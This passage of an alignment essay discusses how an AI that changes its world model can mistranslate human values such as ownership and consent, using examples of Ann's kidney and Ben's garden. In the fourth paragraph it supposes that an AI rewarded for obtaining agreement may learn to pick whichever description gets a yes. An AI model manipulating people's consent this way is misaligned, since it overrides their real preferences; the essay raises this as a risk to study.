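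The new model may also lack a variable for something a person cares about. Suppose it predicts who will use each piece of land but has no variable for owners, and the AI gives Ben the same utility *c* in every state because it can't find his title. Summing utilities then adds *c* to every option's total, so his interest in owning the garden has no effect on the choice. Under maximin, if *c* is lower than everyone else's utility, every option scores *c*, and nobody's interests can affect the choice.

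### Fixing the terms, keeping several translations or asking people

One response is to keep the human-level description fixed. The AI could make predictions with any model, but it would have to judge the results using a fixed list of terms, such as whose body, whose garden and who agreed. People could read the list and dispute it, and it would stay the same if the AI's model of physics or chemistry changed. The main objection is that a fixed list leaves out harms that the people who wrote it had no words for. As *The Pointers Problem* notes, genetic engineering might not fit a premodern person's model of the world. Likewise, a list that covers only bodies and land would leave out the harm of an insurer running a detailed model of Ben. The AI would also have to decide which states in its own model count as "Ann agreed", so a fixed list makes the translation between the model and the list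 easier to check but doesn't remove the need for it.

Another response is for the AI to keep several translations, each with a probability. Averaging over them doesn't help, because a probability mixture of linear translations is itself a linear translation. If the AI gives 95% to a translation on which the transplant is a donation and 5% to one on which it is a taking, Ann's utility is again 5.5. The AI could instead require a plan to be acceptable under every translation it considers plausible. That would protect Ann, but with enough candidate translations, almost any plan, even a donation she wants to make, will count as seriously harmful under at least one of them. Keeping the translations separate is still useful because the AI can identify where they differ. Arbital recommends asking the programmers about such ambiguities instead of optimizing for a mixture.

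Ann is the obvious person to ask for consent. *Constituting What Counts* takes a similar view of AI systems in general, arguing for a meeting point where the AI's picture of the world and the human one can interact, so that the AI's reasoning stays answerable to what people care about. The main objection, from *Constructive Alignment* (2026), is that interaction partly creates the preferences it is supposed to reveal. Ann may answer differently depending on whether the AI calls the laboratory's kidney "spare tissue" or "your third kidney". If training rewards the AI for getting agreement, it may learn to use whichever description gets a yes.

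This objection is stronger for the laboratory's kidney than for the two inside her. Ann probably had no settled view about an organ that nobody had grown before, so any description of it will help to form her view. But she already knows she doesn't want a surgeon to take her kidney by force, and a fixed rule in ordinary words would protect her better there than asking her again every time the AI updates its model.

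Asking also requires the AI to find the right people. Arbital warns that an AI told to consult its programmers could lose track of them, just as it loses track of diamonds, if it defines them in terms that its new model doesn't contain. Christiano's reply applies here too, since an AI that learned to recognize people from experience should still recognize them after its physics changes. But even an AI that recognizes Carla has no reason to ask her about Ben's garden if its model of the garden doesn't represent tenants.
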